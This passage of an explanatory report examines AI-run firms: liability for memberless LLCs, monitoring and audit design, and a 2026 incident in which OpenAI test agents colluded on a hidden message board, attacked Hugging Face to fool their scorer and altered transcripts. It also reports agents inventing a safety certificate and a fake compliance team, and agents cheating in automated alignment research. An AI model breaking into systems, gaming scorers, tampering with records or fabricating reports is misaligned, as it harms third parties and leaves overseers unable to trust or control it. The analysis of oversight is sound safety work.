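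Political influence is harder to measure. Researchers could compare what governments do with what most voters want, and see whether the gap widens as wage taxes provide a smaller share of the state's revenue. If a country lived mainly on taxes from AI firms and still followed its voters' wishes for decades, that would be good evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' third premise. The best test of Critch's scenario is whether owners who try to withdraw money from an automated firm, or shut it down, succeed.

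None of these measures would give much warning of a coup, which could happen while labour's share of income was still 60%. More useful indicators of that risk are how many people would have to cooperate for an unlawful order to take effect, and who can change the instructions of the AI systems that the police and army use.

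## Legal responsibility for a firm that no person runs

If an automated firm injures a customer, somebody has to pay, even if no person made the decisions that led to the injury. Courts usually decide who is responsible by looking at what the people in charge did or failed to do. That is harder when those people have left everything to software, and it may be impossible if nobody is in charge.

### The people a company must have

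A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Company law also requires some natural persons, meaning human beings. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, a corporation needs at least one director, and every director must be a natural person. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) says the same limit applies across the American states. British law requires at least one human director.

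Directors owe the company a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first, and a duty of care. A Delaware court added in 1996 that they must try in good faith to set up a system for monitoring whether the company obeys the law. Directors may rely on subordinates they have good reason to trust. These rules do not require directors to make operating decisions themselves, so a board could hand those decisions to an AI agent and review its reports.

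The Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities* points out that someone also has to sign the formation documents and act as registered agent, the contact who receives lawsuits and official letters. Banks ask who ultimately owns or controls a business, and identity systems such as Sweden's BankID accept only people. But the company itself can be the employer.

### How software could control a company with no members

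A limited liability company (LLC) is a flexible American type of business with fewer such requirements. Its owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts. A private contract called the operating agreement sets out how it makes decisions. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that this is enough to put software in control. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

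1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC will do whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The LLC is the legal person, not the software that runs it. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, explains that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's output. The LLC would still have to obey the law, and anyone could sue it. If the software couldn't hire a lawyer, the LLC would lose by default.

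The fourth step is the controversial one. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue without members. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that this definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section allows for periods without members. Virginia's statute even allows an LLC to begin without members.

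A model law that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Fagan notes that this limit is not on the list of rules that an operating agreement can't change, so a founder could perhaps set a longer one. But the limit seems designed to give a business time to find a new owner, for instance after the last one dies, and a judge could reasonably refuse to let a founder extend it indefinitely. Fagan considers the legal position after 90 days uncertain.

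Bayern describes other methods that don't depend on winning this argument. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Each would have a member, but no human would control either. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers to become members and set a rule that any change needs 990 votes. If 20 of them had already agreed to vote against every change, none could pass.

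A single human owner might even be enough. In a piece for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Bayern questions whether it matters that one person can formally change the agreement, especially if a contract forbids it. Without such a contract, the owner could rewrite the agreement and take the money.

A founder needs only one state to accept one of these methods, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that registered it. So Bayern is probably right that a determined founder could get very close to an ownerless firm, even if Scherer is right about the four steps. Opening a bank account for the firm could be harder than setting it up.

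### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's legal argument and finds it alarming. Software that controls a company gains an identity, which lets it trade and build up wealth while hiding that no human is behind it. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over human-run rivals because they cannot be arrested or imprisoned. One example is a company that matches hired killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies.

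LoPucki doubts that any single government could prevent this. Most American states don't know who controls the companies they register. They also earn fees from registration, so they compete to offer light rules. A company that dislikes a new rule can register elsewhere.

The article's evidence that software could run a profitable business was weak, consisting of proposals for online services and programs that had beaten people at chess, Go and *Jeopardy!*. The shop trials of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the claim was premature, though a fraud conducted by email doesn't require stock or staff. A court can also punish software to some extent, by freezing its bank account or ordering a hosting company to shut it down.

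The point about anonymity is stronger, and it applies equally to companies that human criminals control. A 2021 law required most companies to report their real owners to the federal government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Restoring the requirement for those companies would make ownerless ones easier to find, although a founder could still report a false owner.

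### When owners stop checking

Firms that keep their owners are likely to be far more common, and Fagan describes how human oversight could fade in them without anyone breaking the law. Suppose a company sells tax advice, and its software updates itself by reading the latest tax code. At first the directors have human specialists check each update. Once the software is more accurate than the specialists, the directors could stop these checks, just as accountants aren't expected to verify a pocket calculator by hand. They could then meet their duty by confirming that the software is still more accurate, perhaps just by checking that somebody has installed the latest version.

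An agent that runs a firm is harder to judge than a calculator, which does one thing that anyone can test. The agent does many things, and it writes most of the records that directors would use to judge it. A board could reasonably trust software that has beaten specialists on independent tests, but it has much less reason to trust a good report that the software wrote about itself.

Fagan then asks who owns software that has drifted away from its owner, and proposes two old rules of property law. One is accession, under which a new thing belongs to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Suppose a company tells an agent to make a profit, and the agent secretly creates a second business that sells medical software based on the company's inventions. Accession would give the second business to the company. Fagan suggests that the company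 could also be strictly liable for the harm the agent causes, meaning even harm it could not have foreseen.

If nobody can trace the software to an owner, Fagan would apply first possession, the rule that gives a wild animal to whoever catches it. Software on a firm's private server would go to that firm. Software on a public cloud would belong to the first person to gain decrypted access and take control of it, and that person would owe tax on its income. If the software is worth less than the cost of taking control of it, or is doing harm, governments or charities could offer a bounty.

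This would keep untaxed, ownerless software from undercutting businesses that pay tax. But Fagan acknowledges that hacking laws now forbid this kind of capture. A race to seize software that looks abandoned could also lead people to take software whose owner has chosen to stay anonymous. It is unclear who should pay for harm the software did before its capture. Finders would have little reason to come forward if they were liable for that harm, but exempting them would leave the earlier victims unpaid.

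### Who pays for an invented safety certificate

Suppose an AI-run shop imports battery-powered hand warmers. The supplier has no safety certificate, so the agent invents one and puts it on the product page. A battery catches fire and injures a customer, and the injuries cost $500,000. An investor owns the shop through an LLC, a second company operates the agent, and a third developed the model. The shop has $60,000 in the bank and an insurance policy that pays up to $300,000.

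The customer could rely on three areas of law. Negligence covers harm from a lack of reasonable care. Agency law makes a business liable for those who act on its behalf. Product liability can make the seller of a defective product liable even if the seller was careful. The table shows roughly how American courts might treat each party, though the rules vary by state.

| Who might pay | Negligence | Agency | Product liability |
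|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's LLC | Likely, for selling an untested product | The agent's statements count as the LLC's own | Likely, as the seller |
| The owner | Only for personal carelessness, such as ignoring warnings | Not normally | Not normally |
| The operator | Possible, if it supervised the agent badly | Possible, if it controlled the agent | Uncertain, since it supplied a service |
| The model developer | Possible, if it ignored a known fault | Unlikely | Possible, if the model is a defective product |

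The shop's LLC is the easiest party to sue. Courts generally treat software as a tool of the business that uses it, so the shop can't avoid liability by blaming the agent. Air Canada tried a similar defense after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay in 2024. The LLC and its insurer can together pay only $360,000, which leaves the customer $140,000 short. The factory that made the hand warmers is also liable, but it may be abroad and hard to sue.

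The owner's other money is safe unless the owner was personally careless or a court "pierces the veil", ignoring the separation between a company and its owner. Courts sometimes do this when the owner has abused the company to escape liability. The operator is more exposed to liability because its logs may contain earlier cases of the agent inventing documents.

The customer could argue that the developer should have foreseen the lie, since several models had already invented supplier quotes in Andon Labs' simulations. The developer would probably answer that it had told the operator in its terms to check the agent's work. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed, but didn't settle whether a general-purpose model is a product.

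Fraud would be much harder to prove, because it normally requires someone who knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. No person at the shop knew about the certificate. Bayern lists this as an unresolved problem for companies that software controls. The problem could make it harder to prosecute anyone or win punitive damages. It could also help the customer, because an insurer that refuses to cover fraud would have trouble showing that its client had committed any.

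Fagan cites a proposal by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to use objective standards. A court would ask whether the conduct was reasonable and would not need to establish knowledge or intent. This works well for compensation but is less suitable for crimes, where the punishment depends on what a person was thinking.

If the shop had been one of Bayern's memberless LLCs, the customer would have no owner to sue. With no separate operator either, the customer could try to recover the last $140,000 only by suing the developer or the factory.

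### How the EU AI Act applies to agents

The European Union's AI Act aims to prevent harm and doesn't decide who compensates victims. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as "AI systems" under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain products, and systems intended for listed uses such as recruiting or dismissing staff. Those duties would not apply to an agent that buys hand warmers, even if it fabricated the safety certificate, but they would apply if the agent also interviewed job applicants.

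A general-purpose agent has no single intended use. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, it counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

The Act divides duties among the provider of the model, the provider of the finished system, and the deployer, who uses that system. A deployer that turns an ordinary agent into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known faults and allow testing, unless it had clearly prohibited such a change.

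Providers of the most capable models must also assess risks to society. A voluntary code of practice calls for them to test models with the tools an agent would have, and to check for loss of control and collusion with other AI systems.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act fits agents badly. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but many of an agent's decisions have no single correct answer. It also requires human oversight of systems that their makers designed to work without it. For an AI-run firm, the oversight requirement may be the most useful part of the Act, because a person would have to be able to step in when the agent manages staff. The rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

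### California's limit on automated dismissals

California has a narrower rule that starts sooner. From 1 July 2027, employers there may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). The governor signed the act on 30 September 2026. The California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) described it as the first such law in the country.

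If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate its output using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) explains that the employer can't use the output if, for example, software flags an employee as chronically absent but the file shows that the employee was on protected leave. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied on the system and name a human contact.

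The law would have allowed the dismissal at Andon Market, which people approved, but they would have had to check Luna's incomplete attendance records against other evidence. The law could change everyday management more than dismissals, because an AI manager that issues formal warnings on its own would probably break it. A firm with employees in California will therefore need at least one person who can review disciplinary decisions.

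The law doesn't define "primarily relies", so employers and employees will probably fight over the term in court. It also leaves out hiring, promotion and job assignments, which a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). It doesn't protect gig workers. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), the state's labour commissioner, attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law.

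### Proposals for closing the gaps

The simplest proposal is to require every firm to name a person who is legally responsible for it. Courts and regulators could then question that person and punish them for failing to supervise. But a firm could pay a stranger to hold the title, much like Bayern's 1,000 powerless members. The rule would work only if the person could see the firm's records and shut the firm down. It would also have to apply nationally, or firms would register in a state without it.

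**Compulsory insurance or capital.** In the hand-warmer case, a $500,000 policy would have paid the customer in full without anyone having to prove who was at fault. Insurers would also have a reason to charge more for unreliable agents. But shared models make accidents harder to insure. If 10,000 shops each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500,000 accident in a year, the expected cost is $5 million a year, or $500 per shop. If a faulty model update caused that accident in 5% of the shops at once, claims would total $250 million, or fifty years of premiums at that rate. A minimum capital requirement avoids dependence on one insurer, but one high enough to protect customers would keep many small firms out.

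**Registration of agents.** A register linking each agent to an owner would help victims find out whom to sue, and less software would fall under Fagan's first-possession rule. It wouldn't help victims if the owner couldn't pay, and criminals wouldn't register their agents. Officials would also have to decide what counts as one agent, which is hard when a firm can run a thousand copies and delete them the same day.

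**AI that obeys the law.** Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed in 2025 that developers design agents to refuse illegal orders, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. The law would place duties directly on the agents without having to give them rights. Scholars writing in Technical.ly also want to teach AI systems to obey the law, partly because memberless LLCs may be possible. This is the only one of the five proposals that aims to stop the agent from inventing the certificate.

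Knowing the law does not ensure that an agent will obey it. In Andon Labs' simulation, Claude Opus 5 proposed cartels even though it could recognise that they might be illegal. Many laws are also vague enough that an agent could follow whichever interpretation suited it. When an agent designed to obey the law broke it anyway, victims would still need someone to compensate them.

**Limited legal personality.** Lawmakers could let an agent own property, make contracts and be sued, without the privacy and political rights that LoPucki fears it would gain through a company. A victim could claim against the agent's assets even if the agent had acted without anyone's authority. But the victim would gain no more from suing an agent with no money than from suing an empty company, and the agent's owner could use it to avoid liability. Fagan adds that the agent could hide its income and debts by creating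 untraceable agents of its own, just as a human owner could.

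## Overseeing an organisation that runs itself

Liability law mostly decides who pays after something has gone wrong. Preventing harm, or stopping it early, depends on oversight. An automated firm would make far too many decisions for a person to approve each one.

### Why people can't check every decision

Suppose a firm makes 100,000 decisions a day, such as changing a price or answering a complaint, and 10 of them are harmful. If a person needs five minutes to check each decision, checking all 100,000 would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers, and the firm would no longer be automated in any useful sense.

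Suppose that people review 200 random decisions a day. Each day they have about a 2% chance of seeing a harmful one (200 × 10/100,000 = 0.02). On average they find the first after 50 days, by which time the firm has made about 500 harmful decisions.

Reviewers who check one decision in 500 at random find, on average, one in every 500 harmful acts, however rare those acts are. If the firm made one harmful decision a day instead of 10, reviewers would need about 500 days to find the first. To find the first after about 50 harmful acts, the firm would have to review ten times as many decisions. Random checks are therefore good for measuring common mistakes but poor at catching rare, serious ones.

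An AI monitor that reads every decision could do much better. If it catches 80% of the harmful decisions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it sends people about 108 cases a day, which two reviewers could handle. Only 8 are harmful, so the reviewers may get into the habit of dismissing flags. The monitor also misses two harmful decisions a day.

### Monitors that share the agents' blind spots

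A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may make the same mistakes and approve their bad decisions. This is another case of correlated failure, and it is more dangerous here because the monitor is meant to catch those mistakes. If both miss a kind of harm, only the random sample can catch it, so the firm would again commit about 500 harmful acts before anyone noticed.

A second monitor helps only if it catches harmful decisions that the first one misses. If each monitor misses 20% of harmful decisions, both will miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if their mistakes are identical.

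| Method | Cases people review each day | Harmful decisions found each day, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 200 | 0.02 |
| One monitor | About 108 | 8 |
| Two monitors with independent errors | About 210 | 9.6 |
| Two monitors with identical errors | About 108 | 8 |
| Random sample, plus a monitor with the agents' blind spot | About 300 | 0.02 |

Real monitors would fall somewhere between independent and identical. A firm could estimate where two monitors fall by planting decisions it knows are harmful and counting how many both miss. This test only covers harms that somebody has thought of.

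In 2025, Andon Labs had several layers of checks on the AI agents that ran its vending machines. Staff read almost every conversation with customers, and AI overseers looked for obvious misconduct in the agents' other output. To save money, each overseer saw only a short stretch of messages, so it often couldn't tell whether an agent was telling the truth. Another model later searched much longer extracts for problems that had developed slowly. This was sensible for seven vending machines, but the company already considered it unsustainable for people to read everything the agents produced.

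### The Hugging Face incident

An alarm is useful only if someone understands it and acts on it. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards off. The agents should have been isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

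OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
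| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its investigation and discovered that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

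The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and other states have asked it to preserve documents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

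Training was part of the cause. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes been rewarded after exploiting flaws in their environment, which would have encouraged them to do it again. Researchers who studied the incident think that better security controls alone won't prevent similar ones, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI didn't publish the exact instructions it had given the agents, so outsiders can't tell how much the wording contributed (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

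The agents' behaviour is only a rough guide to what would happen in an ordinary firm. Their assigned task was hacking, so they had more reason to break into systems than an agent that sells insurance would. They also had very large budgets, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack.

The human failures could happen anywhere, though. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sightings in May and the discovery in July. When staff dealt with the outage, the incident response leaders didn't realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although another team had seen agents using one in May. In a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators called the incident "a major warning shot".

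### Other things that weaken oversight

One problem is that agents can act faster than people review their work. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the message board and exchanged over a thousand messages, so a reviewer who checked once a day would have found out late. A firm can review reversible decisions, such as price changes, after they take effect. It should require approval before making payments to new suppliers, dismissing staff or taking other decisions that are hard to undo.

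The people who approve these decisions also need to know the work. A loan officer who hasn't assessed an application in five years may not notice that the AI has misjudged one. A firm could have its staff handle a share of cases without AI so that they keep their skills, but this costs money and looks wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong.

A firm may also come to depend on the AI service it needs to supervise. If one service takes all the orders, stopping it means stopping sales, so the owner has a reason to explain away a warning. Investigating an incident may also depend on AI. The Record reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work.

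Losing the employees who might report wrongdoing has political effects, and it also leaves an owner with fewer independent accounts of what the firm is doing. When a co-founder asked who made sure that prices were fair at one of Andon Labs' vending businesses, an agent invented a pricing team with a compliance officer. It claimed that at least two members reviewed every change, and it supplied names when he asked for them. He knew that the team didn't exist, but the owner of a much larger firm might not realise that a team had been made up.

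A firm could give its agents a way to report concerns directly to a person. This should help when one agent has a faulty instruction or a false record, but it would help less when every agent runs on the same model and none of them detects the problem.

### Harm that no single agent causes

Agents can each follow their rules and still do harm together. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, who work at the bank Santander, demonstrate this with a model of lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has shorter credit histories, so the bank is less certain about them. Each agent calculates a cautious score:

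score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

Here λ sets how heavily the agent penalises uncertainty. Suppose λ is 1, the bank approves scores of at least 65, and two applicants both have an estimated creditworthiness of 70. The one with a long credit history has an uncertainty of 3, scores 67 and gets the loan. The other, with a shorter history, has an uncertainty of 8, scores 62 and doesn't. A monitor that checks whether agents treat equal scores equally finds no fault in any decision, yet the bank as a whole turns away far more people from one group.

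The same thing can happen with permissions. If one agent may add suppliers to a list and another may pay any supplier on it, together they can pay a company that doesn't exist, although neither could alone.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the pattern of all decisions as well as each decision. One of their measures is

M = 1 − D/ln 2

where D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the observed pattern is from the expected one. M is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap at all. In a simulation they built for the purpose, this kind of monitoring gave an earlier warning than waiting for a prohibited outcome.

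The result is an illustration, since it doesn't come from a working bank. The measure also depends on the bank's expectations. If the bank bases them on last year's lending and that lending was already unfair, continued unfairness will look normal. Someone has to decide what a fair pattern of lending would be, because the monitor can't determine that.

### When AI does the safety research

Oversight is hardest when AI does AI safety research, because a mistake there could weaken the checks on every later system. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could do this research. The agents had to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

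Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method and had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to apply it. A separate program then scored the retrained model, and the agents used the result to plan their next attempt, for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was

(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

so 0 meant no improvement and 1 meant a perfect result. The program combined three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. A method that scored 0.5 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third would get 0 overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by training the model for one test.

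The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the faults didn't disappear. In two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect result.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But being able to make that many attempts is an advantage, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

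The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and in a few they disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 also classified the suspected cases, so the count could leave out any kind of cheating that the model doesn't recognise.

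In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. The model it trained scored 65% on a safety audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for efforts to use today's models to make their successors safer, but the audit covers only faults that people already know how to measure.

Chen and colleagues accept that their agents would have no target to work towards if a fault had no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that this is a major limitation because researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to infer how it would behave from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and people are not reliable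 judges of how much that evidence shows.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even without trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't think to look for them.

Combining many studies can make the problem worse. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong assumption would hide the fault from all of them, the chance is at least 5%. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share such assumptions.

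Human researchers share assumptions too, and scientists have often corrected them over time. Bowkis and colleagues reply that safety researchers may not get the chance, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be a dangerous model already in use. Their case is an argument, so it doesn't show how often automated research would go wrong.

It isn't clear who could judge such work. Researchers could split a hard question into parts that people can check, but the parts may share an error. They could also train AI on questions with known answers and hope that its good judgement carries over to questions without them, but they couldn't confirm this directly. A more practical test is for one team to build a hidden fault into a model and see whether automated researchers find it, though this would only test for faults that people know how to create.

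For now, it seems reasonable to let AI work on faults that people can measure, while people decide whether the overall evidence is good enough to release a model. They will sometimes be wrong, but their mistakes are less likely to match those of the system they are judging.

### Limits, separate duties and records

Some safeguards work even if nobody notices a problem. One of Andon Labs' agents sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. A rule in the payment software that capped credit at $100 per customer would have stopped the sale, whatever the customer said to the agent. A firm also needs limits on totals, because an agent that can't make one payment of $50,000 might make 1,000 payments of $50.

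Companies have long reduced fraud by making sure that whoever orders goods doesn't also approve the payment. An AI-run firm can do the same by giving agents separate accounts and passwords. Ideally, the agents would also run on different models, which the shopkeeper and chief executive in Project Vend did not.

Records are useful only if the agents can't change them. Agents in the Hugging Face incident altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, though only on a small scale. A firm should keep its logs in a system that its agents can't write to or delete from. It should also compare the logs with outside evidence such as bank statements, because an agent can leave something out without altering anything.

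Even complete records can be too long for people to read. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and gave much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". Limits on spending and authority are the most dependable of these measures because they work even if nobody reads the records, but they don't prevent harm that costs little, such as a cruel message to a customer.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

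An outside auditor can question things that the firm's own staff have come to accept. METR's investigation of the July incident shows what auditors can find and what limits them. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness makes them easier to trust, but an auditor with a legal right of access wouldn't face this pressure.

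According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations, which could take weeks or months, to establish whether agents deceived people and whether a company's planned fixes address the cause. An automated firm could make millions of decisions in that time, so an audit after an incident is better at preventing another incident than at limiting the damage from the first.

Evaluators who work inside a company continuously, as Anthropic plans to allow, could notice problems much earlier. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, did a pilot review at OpenAI and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

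That is a strong argument for letting evaluators stay long enough to check the repairs. They should also be free to report a serious problem to someone outside the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack. Without evaluators' reports, regulators might not hear about such a model.

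### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For an automated firm, it might claim that harmful decisions are rare, that monitors catch most of them, that spending limits cap the damage from the rest, and that people can stop the firm within an hour. Each claim would need its own test. The firm would also state in advance which test results would prove the case wrong, such as a planted fraud going undetected for a week.

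A written case is more useful than a list of safeguards because a reader can see which claim everything else depends on. In OpenAI's tests, the claim that agents couldn't communicate with one another had already proved false in May, and a written case might have made it obvious that the rest of the argument needed review. But a case is only as good as the people who judge it. If AI writes the argument, gathers the evidence and checks the result, the case is open to all the problems that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

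### Stopping a firm that is still running

As of August 2025, none of Andon Labs' vending agents had refused to be shut down. Even when the software complies, stopping a whole firm is harder than switching off a program, because staff still need their wages, deliveries are on the road, and customers may rely on the service. A shutdown also stops about 99,990 harmless decisions a day to prevent 10 harmful ones, which makes it tempting for the owner to wait for more evidence.

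A firm can make the choice easier by planning to stop in stages. It could first block new contracts and unusual payments, then suspend the department with the problem, and shut everything down only if that fails. People would need an up-to-date list of debts and orders that doesn't depend on the AI, and enough practice to run essential services by hand. The plan should specify who has the authority to stop the firm and which warnings require it, so that the decision doesn't fall to whoever is on call.

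The firm then has to test the plan. A drill would measure how long it takes all the agents to stop after the order is given, and check whether any of them still has a working password. Partial measures can fail quickly. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July 2026 and revoked the agents' credentials, but by 8 July agents had found another way to exchange messages.

OpenAI has since paused parts of its work more than once. OpenAI says it stopped running its most advanced models on some research tasks immediately after the incident. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training runs were still on hold then, Fortune (2026) reports. In September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again.

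That training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. These pauses are evidence that a leading AI company can stop valuable work when it is worried. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart, and its existing products could keep earning money during the pause, whereas a fully automated retailer that stopped its agents would have no such income.

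### The White House accord

The main American attempt to make such safeguards standard is a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will also test the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board will review the audit reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

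These layers would address several of the failures at OpenAI, where warnings existed but didn't reach the right people. However, the accord has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The companies also hire their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though her own firm sells this kind of assessment. Separately, the Federal Trade Commission is using its existing powers to investigate several AI companies and expects to compel executives to testify.

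By early December, the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for a board committee to hold the first compliance review by then. The accord covers SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a shop or bank that used their models to run itself would have no duties under it.
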